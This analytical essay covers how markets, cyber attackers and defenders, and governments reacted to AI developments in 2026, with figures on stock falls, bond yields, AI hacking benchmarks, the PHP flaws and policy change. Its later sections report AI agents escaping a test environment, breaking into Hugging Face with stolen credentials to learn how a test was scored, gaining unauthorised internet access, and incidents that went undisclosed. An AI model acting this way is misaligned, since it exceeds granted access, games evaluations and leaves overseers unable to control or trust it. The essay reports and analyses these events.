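On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%. Companies respond to weak sales by replacing more workers, which weakens sales further, and nothing stops the cycle. The essay named real businesses, including the food-delivery company DoorDash, and shares in companies it named fell when markets opened on Monday. The Dow lost about 800 points that day.

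In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman says he thinks the essay may have contributed to the Dow's fall, although it offered no new facts. He also lists other reasons investors had to be nervous: the Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, Trump had announced new ones, and people feared an American attack on Iran. The falls in the shares of companies the essay named are better evidence of its influence than the Dow's fall, since a tariff dispute gives investors no particular reason to sell shares in a food-delivery app.

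An investor who thinks the scenario is absurd may still sell because they expect others to, as with the newspaper story in Diamond's account of bank runs. But a story can also make people think through a risk they had neglected, and then the new price might be more accurate than the old one.

The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm pointed to an 11% annual rise in job postings for software engineers and to stable daily use of AI at work. The firm also argued that the spiral would slow because companies replacing workers that quickly would need so much more computing power that its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. But the rebuttal was about the economy in 2028, and share prices can fall today in response to a scenario even if it never happens.

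### November 2026

The S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October 2026, then fell sharply twice in November. The table shows daily moves and the index's distance from the record, which is calculated from the published figures.

| Date | S&P 500 | Nvidia | Below the record | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −4.4% | −9.3% | 6.0% | Midterm results two days earlier |
| 6 November | +0.3% | +2.8% | 5.7% | Strong hiring in October |
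| 20 November | −3.7% | −13.8% | 11.7% | Doubts about AI spending; scandal at Nvidia |
| 23 November | About +5% | +33% | About 7% | Nvidia's chief executive returns |
| 1 December (afternoon) | +0.9% | +2.5% | 5.3% | Strong economic data; higher oil prices |

The Dow fell by 3.4% on Thursday 5 November, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The usual explanation is that candidates who favoured limits on data centres had won in the midterm elections. The timing does not fit this explanation well, because the votes were in by Wednesday, when the Dow rose by 3%, its best day after a midterm since 1982. However, AI shares reacted sooner than the index. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell by 3.2% on Wednesday while other shares rose.

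AsiaOne's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026) also cites older worries about high borrowing costs and a possible bubble in AI shares. The yield on ten-year American government bonds had topped 5.30% in October, but it fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November, so rising borrowing costs can't explain why shares dropped that day. Shares soon recovered, and by 11 November the index was within 2.6% of its record, according to The Daily News' *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026).

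The fall on 20 November had more causes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned eight days earlier amid questions about whether the company's chips had reached China despite American export controls. Nvidia's shares fell even though the company had just reported better results than analysts expected. The United States was at war with Iran, and oil cost more than $92 a barrel. Troise and Veiga (2026) note in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that most shares outside technology rose that day and that the ten-year yield fell from 5.04% to 4.93%. The war and the bond market may have made investors more cautious over the autumn, but neither is a good explanation for a one-day fall concentrated in AI shares.

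The S&P 500 had its best day since April 2025 after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. It regained about $3 trillion of the roughly $8 trillion it had lost since October, according to *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). No AI system had improved or got worse over the weekend. Because the index can gain 5% when one executive is reinstated, it is a poor measure of how the world responds to a new model.

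An even shorter swing followed Anthropic's announcement on 1 December that its models had found a theoretical way to solve mathematical problems that encryption depends on. The company's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, fell by more than 4% and then rose until they were up 5.2% within one day, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

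The national share of telephones on dial service grew smoothly because each city was a small part of the total. The American stock market now has much less of this smoothing, because ten companies make up 40% of the S&P 500. Eight of the ten are technology companies, so news about AI moves a large part of the index at once.

### Bond yields around model releases

People tend to remember the days when markets moved dramatically, so a few such days are poor evidence. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, instead looked at American government bonds around every major model release. Bonds are useful because they have no direct connection with AI. If investors expect AI to make everyone richer, or fear that it will kill everyone, they have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. If they think AI merely makes the future more uncertain, they should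 save more and rates should fall.

The original study covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 version covers 30, from November 2022 to December 2025. In both, long-term yields fell around releases and stayed lower for weeks. In the larger sample, yields on some bonds fell by an average of just over 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside experts had early access to some models.

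To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured yields around them. For the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, random dates gave results as extreme as the real ones about 4% of the time, with a correction for testing many bonds at once. For a period twice as long, the figure was 13%. A second test, which shifted the yields in time relative to the releases, gave weaker results (8% and 15% for the same two periods).

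The effect is small and gradual compared with ordinary market moves. On 1 December 2026, the ten-year yield rose 0.12 points in one day in response to economic data and oil prices, about as much as the average release moved yields over several weeks. An average over 30 releases could still hide a jump after one of them. The study also found little consistent change in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares, which could mean investors hardly reacted or that rises after some releases cancelled out falls after others.

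Thirty releases is a small sample, and they aren't thirty separate tests because their windows overlap. Sixteen of the releases were in 2025. If each has a window of 61 trading days, an average trading day that year falls in about four windows, so the method has to assume that the effects of different releases add up. The result remains statistically significant when any one release is removed, but not when certain pairs or triples are.

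The result also depends on which releases are included. The study's main sample contains only closed models. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models whose weights anybody can download, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved in much the same way around both kinds, so the difference is hard to attribute to capability. Björkegren also finds the original estimates puzzlingly large, since they imply that releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of around 4.25%. The evidence that bonds respond to AI releases is moderate, and the direction of any response is unsettled.

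Comparing companies' share prices gives a slightly clearer picture. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points over the three days around 29 releases by leading developers. The gap was 0.3 points for 36 releases by other developers. More than a third of the larger gap opened the day before the release, so a developer that measures the world's response from release day would miss that part.

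### When does a repricing reach the real economy?

A sudden repricing can be correct and harmless. If AI will take a quarter of a publisher's future profits, a prompt fall in its share price gives owners, staff and lenders years of warning, and a slow fall would give them less. The American economy grew by about 4% in 1988, the year after the 1987 crash. On the day of the 4.4% fall in November 2026, new figures showed fewer Americans claiming unemployment benefits and faster productivity growth. For most AI systems, share prices aren't among the conditions that a safety guarantee describes. A fraud detector, for example, works just as well after a crash. The guarantee is at risk only if the new prices change what people and companies do.

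Fears about AI can harm a company most directly through credit. Suppose a software company earns €100 million a year before interest and pays €80 million of it in interest on a €1 billion loan at 8%. Its lenders read about AI and refuse to renew the loan for less than 12%. Interest now costs €120 million a year, and the company fails even though it has lost no customers. In February, shares in Apollo, KKR and other firms that manage private loans fell by 3 to 11% in a day because investors had a similar worry, that weak software companies might not repay. The shares regained between 0.2 and 5% the next day.

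Krugman argued at the time that debt was the only way AI could cause a recession, and saw no evidence that the losers from AI owed enough to cause one. But the companies building AI have borrowed heavily. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a customer that spends the money on its chips, so trouble at either company hurts both. According to the Bank's figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and other commitments, including some that don't appear on their balance sheets, exceed $4 trillion.

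Investment could fall next. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. They say the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match this spending. If investors stop believing in those profits, the companies will find it harder to raise money and may cancel data centres. That would hurt builders, power companies and chip makers. The Bank credits AI investment with supporting growth across the world economy.

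Forced selling is a third route, and the one most like the 1987 crash. The Bank found that some hedge funds had amplified recent market moves by selling to reduce their borrowing. It judged that the effects on other markets had been limited, but warned that in a worse shock investors might sell government bonds to cover losses on shares. It also thinks advanced AI is tying financial firms together because they rely on the same technologies and suppliers. If many funds use the same AI model to decide when to sell, each fund's tests will miss the effect of their combined selling, as tests of portfolio insurance did.

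When a company's share price falls, managers may also cut staff to reassure investors before any AI can do the work. There is little sign of this so far in American figures. Employers hired many more people in October 2026 than economists had expected, and advertised more jobs at the end of the month. Household spending may be more exposed. A preliminary survey in early November found that confidence had fallen among Americans with the largest share portfolios and risen among everyone else.

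These results are reassuring about short falls. The S&P 500 recovered most of its first November loss within a week and more than half of its autumn loss by 1 December. A company with a loan due in two years can wait out a fall like that. If prices stayed low for two years, it would have to refinance on the terms available then, and so would every other borrower whose loans had come due.

A lasting fall could also break a safety guarantee if the developer that gave it runs out of money. Many safety cases rely on the developer to watch for misuse, repair faults and withdraw a model if necessary. Without the developer, there may be nobody left to do this, even though copies of its openly released models keep running and customers still depend on its other models. A safety case that covers several years therefore needs to specify who would take over the monitoring and how they would pay for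 it.

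## How attackers and defenders have reacted

A successful attack on a computer system does damage directly, whereas a fall in share prices may change nothing else. The attacker also chooses where to do the damage. Most evidence about drift consists of averages over customers, months or cities, which are a poor guide to an attacker who looks for the point where a small effort changes the outcome most.

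Suppose the online shop has 500 machines that anyone on the internet can reach, and each has a 1% chance of missing an important security fix. On average the shop is 99% up to date. But if the machines are independent, the chance that an attacker who checks them all finds a way in is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

If the shop cuts the share of unfixed machines to 0.1%, its average is excellent and the attacker still has a 39% chance.

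Attackers can also switch methods abruptly when their costs change smoothly. In the earlier fraud example, hijacking an account was more profitable than using stolen cards once it cost less than €155. If the cost falls from €156 to €154, the fraudster's best average profit rises only from €5 to €6, but the fraudster switches from using stolen cards to hijacking accounts. The detector's miss rate depends on the method.

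### A steady trend and a sudden result

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that METR's time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, most of them in software, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible kind of error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute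 tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, tenfold increases are closer to equally hard, so the recent part of the trend is more trustworthy.

Hacking tests from the same months gave very different results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for AI models to attack. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the range, while both Astra models did in every completed run. OpenAI released the three models between July and November 2026. The range took five months to build. AISI's chief executive had expected it to last "a lot longer", according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra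 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though it gave them no passwords. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that the range is smaller than most company networks and has no real users. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on cyber attacks, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

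Part of the jump comes from the scoring. An attack succeeds only if the model completes every step, so small gains at each step add up. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model gets one try at each, and it fails any given step with probability $f$. It completes the whole attack with probability

$$(1-f)^{32}$$

The model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time when $f$ is 20%, about 3% when $f$ is 10%, 27% when $f$ is 4%, and 77% when $f$ is 0.8%. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. So a steady fall in errors could turn a model that usually fails into one that nearly always succeeds within a release or two.

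AISI's earlier and easier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and its results show progress that a count of finished attacks would have missed until April. AISI reported that month that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, which never finished.

Averages over many separate tasks also rise less abruptly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor on challenges that use real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. This is still a very fast rise for one new model. But as with the telephone exchanges, each target can switch suddenly from safe to unsafe while the average climbs.

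Pass rates also hide progress once a model always succeeds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%, but the median successful attack took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Safeguards keep most of this ability away from the public for now, though they offer less protection against a model that attacks unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Users can also remove the safeguards from open models, whose weights anybody can download. AISI found that in 2025 open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in its cyber tests. The gap has since narrowed to about 4 to 6 months, and the NCSC expects comparable ability in open models during 2027. Every attacker will get the ability on the day an open model matches the latest jumps, but AISI cautions that the lag it measured may not predict how soon that will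 happen.

Developers can't easily slow progress in hacking alone either. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

### How soon attackers use a new flaw

The usual measure of what attackers do outside simulated networks is the time to exploit. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, defines it as the time from the release of a fix to the first known attack that uses the flaw. Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and 5 days in 2023. Its *M-Trends 2026* report put the figure for 2025 at about minus seven days, meaning that on average the first known attack came about a week before the fix.

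VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, measures the time to exploitation from the day a flaw is entered in the public catalogue. It counted 432 flaws that became known as exploited in the first half of 2025. Attackers had used 32% of them on or before the day of entry, up from about 24% in 2024.

Both figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited, and attackers never use most flaws. A company therefore can't use the figures to predict whether or how soon attackers will exploit the next flaw it hears about. A negative average also combines attackers who find a flaw themselves and use it in secret with attackers who study a published fix to work out what it repairs. If more of the secret attacks come to light, the average falls even when nobody has become quicker at working from published fixes.

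Recent figures also tend to understate how long attackers take. Suppose attackers use half of all exploited flaws after 10 days and the other half after 400. The true average is 205 days, but an analyst who looks at this year's flaws at the end of the year will have seen almost none of the slow half and will report an average close to 10. Mandiant's average has fallen too far from 63 days, and over too long a period, for this error to explain all of the drop. However, most of the drop had happened by 2023, before AI models could do much of the work, so it is weak evidence about AI.

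### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The clearest case so far involves PHP, the programming language that about 70% of websites use. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 and left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team called Calif, with help from AI, found a way to exploit the bugs, which had been in PHP for more than a decade (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Someone assessing a website's risks in 2025 could have judged the bugs harmless and been wrong a year later, even though the website's software hadn't changed.

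Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, about the flaws. The foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before it published them on 21 October, but word leaked before then. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the fixes were published. Whittaker thinks that some skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently.

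Many people expected disaster, and operators around the world hurried to install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's later *PHP2Shell postmortem*. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

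*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) described "mass activity" soon after the release. Both accounts can be true, since attackers can try many servers but get into few of them.

So defenders caused the sudden change that most people noticed in those days. Suppose a company had tested an AI research assistant that looks up facts on news sites and Wikipedia. If those sites had blocked it that week as a precaution against someone else's attack, the conditions it operated in would have changed overnight.

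A large host had months of warning, but a small operator heard the news on 21 October. InfoQ reports that a small operator might spend the day working out whether it ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. The fixes covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, and sites on 8.1 or older are the hardest to repair, according to Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026).

The alarm may have been justified even though little happened, because a forecast of disaster can prompt people to prepare and so prevent it. But Whittaker also points out that the flaws were hard to exploit, which would have kept most attackers out even if defenders had been slower. We can't separate these explanations using one episode. The danger also outlasted the week. Many servers remained unfixed, and on 26 October *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further flaw that would get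 no emergency fix.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Defenders in the PHP case responded to real attacks, while those in cryptography have responded to mathematical results. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses their models had found pose no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency wanted both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the statement did not announce a pause.

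Encryption has a sharper cutoff than most defences. A cipher protects everyone who uses it until somebody has a practical way to break it, and then it may protect nobody. Older messages are also at risk, because an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them once a method exists. Replacing encryption is slow, and in 2022 the American government set 2035 as its target for protecting its systems against future quantum computers.

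The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, for careful disclosure but against slowing research. Goldwasser wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

The strength of this argument depends on how soon others would find the same weakness compared with how long a repair takes. Suppose other researchers would find it after two years on average, with the same chance every month. The weakness then has a 78% chance of staying secret for six months, which is good enough for a software fix. It has less than a 1% chance of staying secret for ten years, about as long as it takes to replace a widely used cipher.

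A pause might still reduce the number of dangerous methods that could leak in the next few months. But if the researchers stop, defenders won't learn which ciphers to replace first. A pause therefore makes most sense if it is short and people use the time to start replacing the ciphers already known to be weak. Goldwasser's argument is stronger against an open-ended pause.

### Do defenders gain as much?

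Many people expect AI to help defenders as much as attackers, since both can use the same models. Defenders also have some advantages. A company can search its own code before releasing it, and once everyone has installed a fix, no attacker can use that flaw again. The PHP flaws support this view, because the researchers who found them wanted them fixed and gave the largest hosts a head start. The British government is also exploring frontier models for its own cyber defence, according to its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

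But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that attackers were already using in devices at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls. Organisations completely fixed only about 54% of them over the year, and the median fix took 32 days. The NCSC now asks for fixes "within hours (rather than days)" on internet-facing systems.

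Equal gains in skill can therefore leave defenders worse off. Suppose attackers need 10 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and a company takes 32 days to install it, so the company is exposed for 22 days. The company spends two of its 32 days on skilled work and the other 30 waiting for approvals and for a time when the system can be offline. Now suppose AI makes skilled work ten times as fast for both sides but, as with the hospital, does not shorten the waiting. The attackers then need one day and the company needs 30.2, so the exposure grows to about 29 days.

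Software maintainers can also fall behind in fixing the bugs that others find. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports but has about as many contributors as before. The foundation's director told Reuters that it had one full-time member of staff. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now uncover.

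The claim that attackers and defenders gain equally is most plausible for a large host that controls its own machines and can update them centrally, and least plausible for old systems with no owner able to change them. Attackers can choose which to target, so if the average defender improves, they may mainly move to the old systems.

The NCSC's first piece of advice is to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there. This works however fast attackers become. With 0.1% of its machines unfixed, the online shop could lower an attacker's chance of finding a way in from 39% to about 5% by cutting the number of machines that outsiders can reach from 500 to 50.

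Speeding up repairs is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. If a fix reaches every machine within an hour, there is no time to discover that it is faulty. A company can limit the damage by updating its machines in stages, but the last group then stays open to attack for longer, and an attacker who has studied the fix will look for those machines.

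## How governments, voters and companies have reacted

Political scientists have found that governments tend to leave a policy almost alone for years and then change a lot of it at once. A company arguing that its AI system is safe may therefore be wrong to treat laws and regulators as fixed, even though a legislature may take years to pass a law and attackers can change their methods in days.

### Why slow institutions lurch

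Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones presented this theory in 1993 as punctuated equilibrium, a name they borrowed from evolutionary biology. Politicians can attend to only a few problems at a time, and to change a policy, somebody has to draft a bill, find a majority and overcome the people who like the present rules. Political scientists call these obstacles friction. Pressure for change builds until it is strong enough to overcome them.

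Suppose the gap between a country's rules on AI and what its voters want grows by 1 point a month, and parliament acts only when the gap reaches 24 points. Parliament does nothing for 23 months, then closes the whole gap at once. A parliament with less friction might act at 2 points and pass a small change every second month. Either way the rules move 24 points in two years, so the path length is the same. But a company that watched the first parliament for 23 months would conclude that the rules were stable.

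Most of the evidence comes from public budgets, which are easy to measure. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, compared yearly budget changes in several countries. Most changes were tiny, a few were very large, and there were fewer of moderate size than a bell curve would produce. A common measure of this pattern is kurtosis:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^2\big]\big)^2}$$

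where $x$ is the yearly change and $\mu$ is its average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a budget stays the same in 23 years out of 24, and otherwise rises or falls by a fixed amount with equal probability, its kurtosis is 24.

If officials adjusted each budget in proportion to many small, independent pieces of news, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. The budget figures are therefore good evidence against smooth adjustment, but weaker evidence that friction is the reason. Wars and recessions are large shocks that can cause large budget changes without friction. Pooling different agencies can also produce extreme values. If budget changes have a standard deviation of 1% at half the agencies and 5% at the other half, the pooled kurtosis is about 5.6, even if each agency's changes follow a bell curve.

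Epp and Baumgartner removed several possible artefacts from American federal data and found that the pattern hardly changed (*How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*). Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) provide better evidence for friction itself in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*. They found more friction at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Outside shocks alone would not obviously produce this increase, since they affect early and late stages alike.

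Researchers are less certain how common the very largest changes are. Some think budget changes follow a power law, under which a change ten times as large might be 100 times rarer. Under a bell curve, such a change would be practically impossible. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn that the usual test for a power law, looking for a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, can mislead. A safety analyst can rely on the finding that policy sometimes changes abruptly, but not on a formula for how often changes of a given size occur.

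### From a break-in to a lawsuit

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. According to the legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be after the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR's independent investigation concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

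The best-documented reaction is OpenAI's own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that right after the break-in it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down both because of the break-in and because early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. Outsiders can't tell how much it would have paused without the break-in.

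OpenAI attributed the second pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access on 20 September (*Managing frontier AI risk*). It had announced the pause just hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), but its later account does not give that behaviour as the reason. The pause ended on 1 October.

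OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. By November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

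In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. At a staff meeting that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, says the discussion followed viral warnings from former researchers, resignations and the disclosures about escaping agents. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI may therefore have had commercial reasons to slow down as well.

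In August a coalition of state attorneys general cited the break-in when it demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating after the attack and calls it "entirely foreseeable". California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. It wants a court to order changes, fine the company $2,500 for each violation and take any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. The court has yet to test the allegations.

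The break-in probably played a much smaller part in the midterm elections on 3 November. Voters in ten states faced 41 local measures to restrict data centres (CNBC figures, cited in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026) and approved 40 of them (Arria, *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser*, 2026). Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). But *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the local results to anger over utility bills and pollution, in a fight that environmental organisers had waged for years.

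The table separates reactions with a documented link to the break-in from those that merely came after it.

| Reaction | Time after 21 July | Link to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some research runs | Almost none | Documented: OpenAI says so |
| OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | 4 weeks | Documented, alongside the evidence about Astra |
| Attorneys general demand answers | Within 6 weeks | Documented: they cite it |
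| Coxon resigns; public attention rises | 6 to 10 weeks | Sequence only |
| OpenAI's second pause | 9 weeks | OpenAI cites a new incident |
| Voters restrict data centres | 15 weeks | Sequence only; voters had other motives |
| California sues | 17 weeks | Documented: the suit centres on it |

### What has barely moved

Congress has produced proposals but no law. In August 2026, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reported that lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported the same month that federal review of new models was voluntary. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the news outlet Transformer. Each would create a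 regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Even if the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, became law, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Lawmakers would be setting rules for systems far more capable than any they had seen. Developers would also know the start date, so they might rush out releases that the new rules would forbid.

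On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, although in September a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill.

These reactions fit the finding that friction grows at later stages. Companies changed their practices within days, prosecutors took four months to reach court, and Congress hasn't passed anything yet. But punctuated equilibrium is hard to test on one episode, because a believer can read inaction as pressure building up and action as its release. Most bills never become law, no matter how long they are pending. The theory is a good reason not to treat the present rules as permanent, but it doesn't predict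 when they will next change or guarantee that they will.

Governments can also act without passing a new law. A prosecutor can use an old statute, as California did with its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. An agency can make an informal request, as the National Security Agency reportedly did about cryptography research. A company that tracks only bills will miss these faster routes.

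### Did public opinion jump?

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023. It stayed almost level after that, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

That looks like one jump between two flat stretches. The rise came in the first nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people first encountered the technology. The release may have caused the rise, but the surveys can't establish that. The figure barely moved over the next two years, even though AI improved greatly.

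The question may exaggerate the jump because it offers only a few answers. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person's view has to shift by only about a third of a standard deviation to produce a rise from 38% to 52%. Many people were near the boundary between answers, and the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36% over the same months.

These surveys were taken before the break-in, and the data-centre votes are a poor substitute for newer surveys. Towns tend to hold such votes where opposition is already strong, so 40 wins out of 41 are weak evidence of national opinion. People can also oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity demand while using AI every day. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes opposition that spread over the past year, which seems more like a gradual change than a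 sudden one.

An election can still turn a gradual shift in opinion into a sudden change in policy. Suppose support for banning data centres in a town rises by half a percentage point a month from 48%. A company that wants to build there is unaffected until a vote is held with support above 50%, and then it can't build at all. Statewide policy can change in the same way. Ruddock notes that Gina Hinojosa, who will be the next governor of Texas, had called for a halt to new data centres until legislators could pass restrictions.

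### Acting before a rival pulls ahead

Governments also react to each other, and to what they expect each other's AI to become. Suppose a state thinks that a rival will soon have AI powerful enough to dominate it. It would win a confrontation today with probability $p_{\text{now}}$, and one after the rival's breakthrough with probability $p_{\text{later}}$. Let $c$ be the extra cost of a confrontation today, as a share of what is at stake. The state does better by acting now if

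$$p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{later}} > c$$

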